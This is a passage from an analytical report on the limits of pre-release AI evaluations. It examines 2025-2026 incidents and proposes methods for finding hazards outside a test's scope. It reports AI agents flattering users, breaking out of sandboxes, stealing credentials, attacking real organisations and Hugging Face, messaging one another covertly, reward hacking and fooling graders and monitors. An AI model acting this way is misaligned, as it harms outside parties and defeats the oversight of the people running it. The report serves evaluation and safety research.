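| Elicitation | Some methods would help attackers | The type of method, tools and effort, without the working prompts |
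| Risks left out | Attackers learn where testing is thin | Broad categories and reasons, with sensitive gaps reported to a regulator |
| Contrary results | Some reveal a flaw that still works | How often and how serious at once, technical details after a fix |

The competitive objection is strongest for the date when internal use began, because rivals can use it to work out how long a company takes to turn a working model into a product. But that date is much less useful to a competitor once the model is on sale, and a company that still considers it too sensitive could instead publish the number of weeks between the main tests and the start of broad internal use.

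OpenAI published how many days Apollo had with Astra. It could have added the same figure for three other outside testers, UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular (which tested the model's hacking skills), in one line each.

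## Comparing evaluations with what happened later

Even a complete system card describes only what the developer's tests found. Incidents are a separate check because they can reveal a danger that was already present when the model passed those tests. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to work out what went wrong. In three of them, the problem occurred during an evaluation.

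### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT became much more sycophantic after an update to its GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

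OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model generally did well on the company's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave a small number of them the new model and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones.

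Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its deployment tests specifically tracked it. The company had to choose between acting on the testers' unease and relying on the good quantitative results, and it chose to rely on the results.

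This was mostly a failure of scope. A longer A/B test with more users probably wouldn't have helped, because people often like it when a chatbot agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so the test partly measured something that training had already increased.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. That should help if OpenAI asks the volunteers what the model gets wrong, but it could easily repeat the mistake if it only counts how many of them like the model.

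### Breaches by Claude models

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular built some of these exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers six of these runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

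That search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So the evidence existed before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but nobody recognised it for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

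Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its system cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour, such as reckless actions to complete a task, so the tests had found the tendency but not how severe it could be. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

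It later built such an exercise in simulation and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the July disclosure, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In the original search, six of 141,006 runs had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the new exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour and many of the original runs probably never had an open connection. But the gap is so large that breaches were probably rare because the situation was rare, not because Mythos 5 was unlikely to act badly in it. Running the usual exercises thousands more times would therefore have been a slow way to find the problem.

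Sampling matters more for Anthropic's conclusion about a third model, an internal research model that stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When it later restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of attempts, which means the original result was mostly luck.

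Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told that they were offline and mostly wrote as if their targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. But in the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

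Further experiments changed the evidence at key moments and let the models continue. Adding signs of a real system at one point led Mythos 5 to write that the target might be real in about 88% of attempts, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 responded much more to information about permission. It continued to interact with a real company's system in about 69% of attempts, but in only 23% after the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted.

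These findings suggest that the misconfigured open connection was not the only cause of the breaches. A properly sealed environment would have prevented them, but the bad tendency behind them would have remained.

Anthropic has made the new scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests, added live monitors that can block an action, and set requirements for outside partners that test models without safeguards. It also checked whether one of its existing monitoring systems, designed partly to catch reckless behaviour, would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

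### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 very difficult tasks called ExploitGym. The models had weaker safeguards than its public ones, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

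In this case, the exposure to risk came from the test itself. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have applied to it.

ExploitGym was also too narrow to measure this hazard. It scores whether an agent completes a task, while the danger came from agents with different tasks pooling their discoveries. Running one agent at a time, however often, would not have shown hundreds of them joining the same attack. The attack didn't improve their scores, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

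Timing also matters, though OpenAI didn't need an extra test to get an earlier warning. Its staff had seen the hazard about six weeks before the attack, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. They fixed the security holes they knew of and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

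The test also put unusual pressure on the agents. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. OpenAI counts the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the main causes, along with reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task or its grader). It later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and attempts to send unauthorised messages both became more common as training went on.

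Most of this account of the warning signs comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and their review did not cover the events in training.

OpenAI quarantined the prototype's weights. It is also isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access, using more computing power for monitors that read models' reasoning, and setting stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. These changes address much of what went wrong, but the warning from May was lost partly because of how staff share information, which OpenAI was still reviewing in August.

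### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, and gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support the proposal, but a human maintainer refused it.

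If unsanctioned actions occur in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, a team that did only ten independent runs would see none about 42% of the time. But the rate differed greatly between models. All 19 actions came from two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol took its two in a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Chance that ten runs show nothing |
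|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 42% |

A tester who ran each model ten times would probably have seen this behavior in Mythos 5 but not in GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 runs between them, an average of fewer than nine each. Nine runs without the behavior can't rule out a rate of 28%, which is higher than Mythos 5's. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 was willing to act this way under these conditions, but very little evidence that the other five models weren't.

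The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol's single case involved an access token left behind by another company's agent. Because one run could encourage misbehaviour in the next, a set of ten independent runs might have shown no misbehaviour more often than the table suggests.

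UK AISI's elicitation was strong enough to bring out the behaviour, but the exercise wasn't set up to measure it, because such exercises test whether an agent can reach its target. In its report on an earlier model, UK AISI noted that its simulated networks didn't penalise actions that would trigger security alerts. The July instructions also didn't tell agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes overstepped even with the right instructions.

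UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The question of how often to test also applies to an evaluator's own precautions. UK AISI is now tightening network controls, adding live monitoring, checking that tasks are solvable, and reviewing old evaluations for similar behaviour.

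Irregular, like UK AISI, had trouble with a test environment. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a misconfigured exercise run by Irregular. Irregular's environment was also involved in incidents at other labs, since an evaluator's mistake can affect several of the developers that rely on it.

### What raised the alarm

The scores raised the alarm in none of the four cases.

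| Case | When it began | When the company or evaluator realised | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | User feedback and other signs from early use |
| Claude breaches | January 2026 | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | Searches of old transcripts |
| Hugging Face attack | 10 July 2026, with earlier signs from May | 19–20 July | A security alert about unusual account activity |
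| UK AISI's runs | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | A security alert about data leaving its systems |

The long delay in the Claude cases is a good reason to read transcripts while a test is running. A capability test already produces a detailed record of what the model did to get its score. Reading that record takes much less work than building a new behaviour test, although it won't show how the model acts in situations the capability test doesn't include.

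### An experiment with reward hacking

Real incidents rarely allow a clean comparison between a model with a known problem and the same model without it. Anthropic made one possible by deliberately training a version of its Opus model to cheat. It trained this model, which it called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were open to reward hacking.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. But it seemed aligned when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain from misbehaving, and the researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong.

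Broad audits can miss misbehavior that occurs only under a specific condition, because most of their scenarios don't include that condition. Suppose an audit has 1,000 scenarios and a model can detect an opportunity to fool a grader in only 20 of them. If it misbehaves in 40% of those 20 and never in the rest, the overall rate is 0.8%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Reporting the 20 scenarios separately would reveal the 40% rate.

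Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The reward-hacking Opus variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight other models attacked in any run, not even Mythos 5, which had behaved so badly in the hacking exercise. The Hugging Face scenario alone would have shown no difference between Mythos 5 and much better-behaved models, so a test based on one incident may not predict well how models will behave in the next.

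The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking in training can make a model willing to attack real systems, because the earlier version of the same model didn't do so. It also demonstrates a false negative, since the researchers knew the hazard was there but the ordinary tests didn't make it obvious. The experiment can't show how often normal training produces such a model, because Anthropic chose the flawed environments on purpose. Anthropic considers the result a plausible stand-in for a training run in which the developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

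It is less clear how much reward hacking explains the real incidents. OpenAI's findings about its prototype fit well with the experiment. But Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, and the milder forms that it could measure didn't increase during training. Hacker-Opus is therefore better evidence of what an audit can miss than of what went wrong with Mythos 5.

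### What incidents can't show

Incidents reveal hazards that tests missed, but not how many the tests caught. Suppose that over several years, two developers each build models with 100 hazards in total. One developer's tests catch 90, and four of the remaining ten become public. The other's catch only 20, and four of the remaining 80 become public. An outsider would see four incidents at each company and might conclude that their tests were equally good.

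The number of public incidents also depends on how hard a company searches for them. Anthropic found its first three cases because it searched old transcripts, and the fourth because it was preparing material for outside investigators. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might appear safer. If people punish every disclosure in the same way, companies will have less reason to search.

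Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. Whether OpenAI should have listened to the expert testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update depends partly on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't say. If that happened with one update in twenty, OpenAI had a much better reason to wait than if it happened with nearly every update. The same question applies to the message board seen in May, because staff who watch thousands of agents presumably see a lot of odd behaviour that comes to nothing.

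Retrospective monitoring has a similar problem. OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved, then ran them on old training data. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it doesn't show that monitors built before the attack would have caught the same signs.

### Tests that changed a release

Developers sometimes find hazards before release. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Agents had similarly exceeded their assignments in July, so OpenAI seems to have learned to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release. In 2025, its launch process had used tests for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, mostly to track overall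 progress.

It is hard to know how much harm OpenAI prevented by not releasing the model, because there is no later behaviour to compare with the test results. The model might have caused serious trouble, or the safeguards on the public version might have been enough. Withholding the model also doesn't by itself reduce the risk from using it inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

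Anthropic caught a different problem in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic says it discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments responsible. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities for reward hacking.

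Early correction of this kind wastes less work than cancelling a finished model, and the public would normally never hear about it. But it didn't solve the wider problem. Mythos 5, a later model, still had the worst results of the production models in Anthropic's simulations of the 2026 incidents.

OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model and Apollo's warning about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 were also partial successes. To estimate what share of hazards tests catch, developers would have to record successes like these and false alarms as consistently as they investigate failures. None of the companies involved has published such a record.

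## Testing whether the boundary left a hazard out

A developer's audit team or an outside evaluator can check in six steps whether an evaluation's scope left out a hazard, without waiting for an incident. The first two steps need only published documents, though internal dates help. The third needs records of real use, and the last three need access to a model.

### Step 1: List the hazards independently

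The checkers write and date their own list of hazards before they open the developer's framework, because it is hard to think of what a list omits once you have read it. They can draw on past incidents and on interviews with people who run the systems a model could damage, such as hospital IT staff or election officials. For each hazard, they should state who or what causes the harm, and how. "Several agents with separate tasks share passwords and break into a supplier's system" is specific enough to check, whereas almost any developer could claim to have covered "cyberattacks".

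The checkers then put the two lists side by side in a coverage table. These rows for GPT-6 Astra come from its system card and OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Hazard | In OpenAI's frameworks | Test in the system card | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps a novice make a known pathogen | Tracked category | Several biology tests | Covered |
| An agent attacks a system outside its assignment | Mostly research categories; part of loss of control | Planted targets and simulated tasks | Covered in simulation |
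| An agent contacts the same user's other agents without permission | Mostly research categories; part of loss of control | No published measurement | Gap that OpenAI acknowledges |
| The model changes voters' beliefs over months of conversation | Governance framework only | None | Gap without a reason in the card |
| The model helps build a nuclear weapon | Research category in one, listed in the other | None | Gap without a reason in the card |

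A gap in the table is worth asking the developer about. The developer may have a good answer, but few publish one. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they explain their exclusions, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10%. Cohere at least said that it left out autonomy and nuclear risks because studies of them were methodologically immature. Readers can recheck a reason like that as the research improves.

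Developers are also unlikely to expand their lists of hazards on their own. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated workstream for adding new categories, so the idea isn't new or obviously impractical.

A coverage table can make a careful developer look negligent, because checkers can list more hazards than any company can test for. They should therefore rank their hazards by severity before making the comparison. Checkers may also share the developer's blind spots if they have read the same papers and worked at the same companies, so a table without gaps is weaker evidence of full coverage than it seems.

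### Step 2: Date each exclusion

Next, the checkers collect every version of the framework and test plan. They mark whatever the developer removed, narrowed or made vaguer, and note which results the developer had when it made each change.

xAI's framework shows why the dates matter. The February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The draft had also committed xAI to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The final version said only that xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications.

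A small change of wording can matter as much as a deletion. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. An outsider could have tried to check whether the rate had doubled. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders no longer have a number to check.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length, so critics can dispute its stated reasons.

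Dates can also be misleading. A framework may be published months after the decision, so xAI could have decided to drop its thresholds before it had any results for Grok 4. A change can also follow an alarming result by coincidence. If a company releases a model every two months, about half of all dates fall within a month after a release. The checkers need to know when staff first saw the result and when somebody first proposed the exclusion, but the published versions rarely include either date.

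### Step 3: Compare the tests with real use

For the third step, the checkers take a random sample of real sessions, including the developer's internal ones, and describe what the model was doing in each. They then look for a test that resembles each activity. If staff leave agents running overnight with access to the company's code and the longest test lasts two hours, the checkers record the mismatch in the coverage table. Long sessions should be overrepresented in the sample because they give a model more chances to do damage.

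Flaw reports can reveal problems that a random sample would miss. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly enough to include problems that have not yet harmed anyone. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that only three let people report anonymously. Most asked for the model's name but not for its version or the product through which the person used it, so a checker may be unable to tell whether a report concerns the version the developer tested.

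Reporting channels also have a limited scope. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. If a form accepts only security vulnerabilities, nobody will use it to report a chatbot that flatters people in distress, so the lack of such reports won't mean the problem is rare. The checkers should therefore combine several channels. Longpre and colleagues built a form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers and databases, which should make combining channels easier if developers adopt the form.

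The checkers can also estimate how much their sample of sessions has missed. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses a simple estimate:

share of encounters with unseen kinds of problem ≈ s/n

Here *n* is the number of encounters with a problem and *s* is the number of kinds of problem seen exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet. With 1,000 encounters and 30 kinds seen once, about 3% of future encounters would involve a kind the checkers haven't seen.

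In simulations where the true share was known, the average estimate was never too low. In one set, it was 29.3%, compared with a true share of 27.7%. But the method requires a record of individual encounters, so it works for a random sample of sessions but not for flaw reports, which don't show how many people had the same problem. It also weights problems by how often they occur, so a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million sessions would hardly change the estimate.

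### Step 4: Move one boundary

The first three steps can show that no test covers a hazard, but not whether the model would do the dangerous thing. To find out, the checkers rerun an existing test with one boundary moved. They might give the agent more time, an internet connection or a second agent to work with. They keep the model version, the number of runs and the scoring rule the same. They also rerun the original test, because comparing the new results with last month's would mix the effect of moving the boundary with the effects of any changes to the model or the software.

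UK AISI's test of Astra came close to this design, because it compared instructions that didn't mention the internet with ones that more clearly ruled it out. If the test had used only the clearer instructions, Astra's attacks on outside targets would have looked very rare.

The comparison needs enough runs to rule out luck. If the model misbehaves in six of 100 runs with the boundary moved and in none of 100 runs of the original test, the boundary very probably matters. If moving it had no effect, all six cases would occur in the moved-boundary runs only about 1.4% of the time. With three cases instead of six, this would happen 12% of the time, so the checkers should do more runs before drawing a conclusion.

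Evaluators who mean to move one boundary can easily move two. Internet access lets an agent reach outside targets, but it also lets the agent look up how to do its task and may make the setting seem more realistic. Evaluators can separate these effects by giving another group of agents an offline copy of the web.

If moving one boundary doesn't change the results, that shows only that this boundary didn't hide a hazard on its own. Some hazards appear only when two boundaries move together. Ten boundaries make 45 pairs, which is usually too many to test, so the checkers should start with combinations they saw in real use. This also keeps them from testing a setting so unusual that a failure in it would reveal little about real use.

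### Step 5: Plant known hazards

Planting hazards measures how well the search works. Someone outside the test team might train a copy of the model to leak a fake password under a rare condition, or put a flaw in a grader. The testers then do their usual work without knowing what was hidden, and the person who hid it counts how much they find.

To test the boundary, the planter should put some hazards inside the written scope and some outside it. If the testers find nine of ten inside and one of ten outside, they search well but in too small an area, and more time on the same tests would hardly help.

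Marks and colleagues' auditing game and Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment each involved one deliberately altered model. A test on one such model can show that a method misses a hazard, but estimating the method's detection rate requires many hazards of different kinds.

Software engineers have more experience with this calculation. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the method to a 1972 proposal by Mills to plant artificial defects in a program before testing it. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects, they have found 80%. If they also find 12 real defects, and real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the program has about 15 real defects (12/0.8) and the testers have missed about three.

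With only 20 planted defects, the 80% detection rate is very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the number of real defects between about 13 and 21.

A more serious problem is that planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues report that other software researchers raised this objection, noting that naturally occurring defects are hard to imitate. If the testers could find 80% of planted defects but only 40% of real ones, the 12 real defects they found would be out of 30, and they would have missed 18. AI evaluators may face the same problem, since a behaviour added in a few hours of extra training could leave clearer traces than one that developed over months.

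The measured rate will also be too high if the testers know that somebody has planted something and search harder than usual. Mixing in models with nothing planted can reduce this effect, and it also shows how often the testers raise false alarms. For these reasons, the detection rate is best treated as an upper limit, so a low rate is bad news and even a high rate is only mildly reassuring.

### Step 6: Compare two independent searches

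Two teams can estimate how many hazards they both missed, without planting any. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many animals in a second catch already have marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards. Its 15 then imply a total of about 30. Chapman's estimator adjusts this calculation for small numbers:

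N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of hazards each team found, and *m* is the number both found. The result is 21 × 16/11 − 1, or about 29.5. Together the teams have found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so four or five should remain undiscovered.

If the two teams had only five hazards in common, the estimated total would be 21 × 16/6 − 1 = 55. Together they would have found 30 different hazards, five more than before, but about 25 would remain undiscovered. The smaller overlap suggests that each team found only a small part of the total.

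These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 3.4 in the first case and 14 in the second. With five in common, the true total could easily be 40 or 70.

#### Why a shared scope makes the estimate too low

The formula works only if team B is as likely to find a hazard that team A found as one that team A missed. Teams with the same risk list, tools and training tend to find the same hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

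For example, a model might have 20 obvious hazards that each team finds with 90% probability and 40 subtle ones that each finds with 10% probability. On average, each team would find 22 hazards, and the two teams would have about 17 in common. Chapman's estimator would give a total of about 29, when there are actually 60.

The estimate is even less useful for hazards outside both teams' instructions. Suppose a model has 60 hazards and both teams' instructions cover only the same 30. The teams might find 20 and 15 of those, with 10 in common. The estimate would again be about 30, which is correct for the hazards in scope. It would suggest that the teams missed about five hazards, when they actually missed 35. The 30 hazards outside the scope can't affect any of the three numbers in the formula, so no calculation from those numbers could reveal them.

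Splitting up the work causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If team A takes biology and team B takes cybersecurity, they will find no hazards in common. If they find 20 and 15 hazards respectively, the formula gives an estimate of 335. The teams also need a rule for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. A loose rule makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

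#### The record in software inspection

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of this method on eight requirements documents that professionals had inspected in experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They compared each estimate with the document's known number of defects. The median estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, one of the better versions had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%.

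*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. But *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008), which used requirements documents from a student course, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so checkers can't correct them by adding a fixed percentage. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that the field had plenty of evaluations but needed more experience with real applications.

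AI safety teams will probably get worse results than software inspectors, who have the whole document and so could find any defect in it. AI evaluators may have only a few days with one checkpoint, and much of what could go wrong depends on tools and situations they never see.

Briand and colleagues warn that an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, because it leads people to stop looking too soon. The estimate is therefore a good reason to continue if it is high, but never a good reason to stop. Four teams would be better than two if at least one of the four chose its own scope.

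### From a gap to an accusation

If the checkers find a hazard beyond the boundary, concluding that the developer was hiding it requires three findings, each supported by its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Innocent explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was outside the boundary | The written scope at the time, and a rerun in which the hazard appears when the boundary moves | The test covered it but elicitation was poor; it arose in later training; an unpublished test covered it |
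| The developer had reason to know | A result, incident report or warning from before the decision that reached the people who set the scope | The warning was one of many false alarms; it seems clear only in hindsight; it stayed with staff elsewhere in the company |
| The developer drew the boundary to avoid the hazard | Messages, drafts, testimony or an admission about why, or a feature with no other plausible use | Too few staff; a flawed test; security or legal limits; a belief that another method would work better |

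OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which establishes the first finding. The testers' unease is some evidence for the second. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it left out such a test to avoid a bad result.

The second finding usually requires internal records, which a developer could show to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose it to legal trouble. They propose agreeing beforehand on how evaluators will publish findings, redact secrets and respond to legal demands for information. Internal records may also help a developer that had a defensible reason for an exclusion, because they can show that it decided on the exclusion before the alarming result.

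A pattern of exclusions can support the third finding, but less strongly than it seems to. If a developer tests for 12 risks and three come close to their thresholds, dropping three tests at random would remove exactly those three only once in 220 times. A developer that drops exactly those three was therefore probably influenced by the results. But staff naturally examine an alarming test more closely than a reassuring one, and they may find real flaws in it. To judge whether flaws were the real reason, the checkers can see whether the developer also drops flawed tests that its models pass easily. If it keeps those, it is at least applying a double standard.

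### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen emissions case, a rare example in which investigators established deliberate evasion, began when researchers moved a single boundary. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) measured diesel cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. The researchers did the study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

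ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes tests of three cars that carried portable measuring equipment over set routes in California. One also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two were also tested on rollers in a state laboratory. On the road, one car exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project award was small, at about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

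These measurements showed that the laboratory test had missed something, but not why. Many diesel cars pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2017) reported that, across 11 major vehicle markets, laboratory-certified light-duty diesels emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real driving. A factor of 15 or more is far outside that ordinary gap, so it justified an investigation, but a fault or a poor design could still have caused it.

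The evidence of purpose came from the cars' software. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the software detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard. EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, notes that, according to EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator (CARB), lists model years going back to 2009. So the cars had been on the road for years while regulators relied on laboratory tests.

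The case is a good argument for testing under realistic conditions, but it differs from AI evaluation in three ways. Nitrogen oxide emissions have a legal limit and a standard measuring instrument, while there is no agreed unit for a tendency to deceive. The researchers could study cars that were already on sale, whereas outsiders need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Volkswagen also exploited a test boundary that regulators had set, while AI developers mostly set the boundaries of their own tests.

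Intent is also harder to infer from an AI model. Somebody had to write the code that made Volkswagen's cars recognise a test. A language model can learn to recognise tests, and behave better in them, without anyone at the company wanting it to. A large gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use is therefore strong evidence that the evaluation was bad, but much weaker evidence that the developer was dishonest.

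### Outcomes that change during clinical trials

Clinical trials are a closer comparison for decisions about what to report. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. The most important outcome is the primary one, and the rest are secondary. If researchers could choose which outcomes to report after seeing the data, they could keep those that make a drug look good and drop the others.

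*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It compared the outcomes in each article with those listed in the protocol or registry entry before the trial started. The articles correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

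Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome. Even by this standard, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 without speculating about motives. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. In emails that *COMPare* quotes, *JAMA* said it would not ordinarily consider letters that simply noted discrepancies with a registration.

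The results show that the authors changed what they reported, but not why. A review that Goldacre and colleagues cite gives some evidence of bias. Across eight studies of its effect, outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. This doesn't prove intent in any particular trial, since a researcher may honestly come to believe that the outcome with the clearest result was the best measure.

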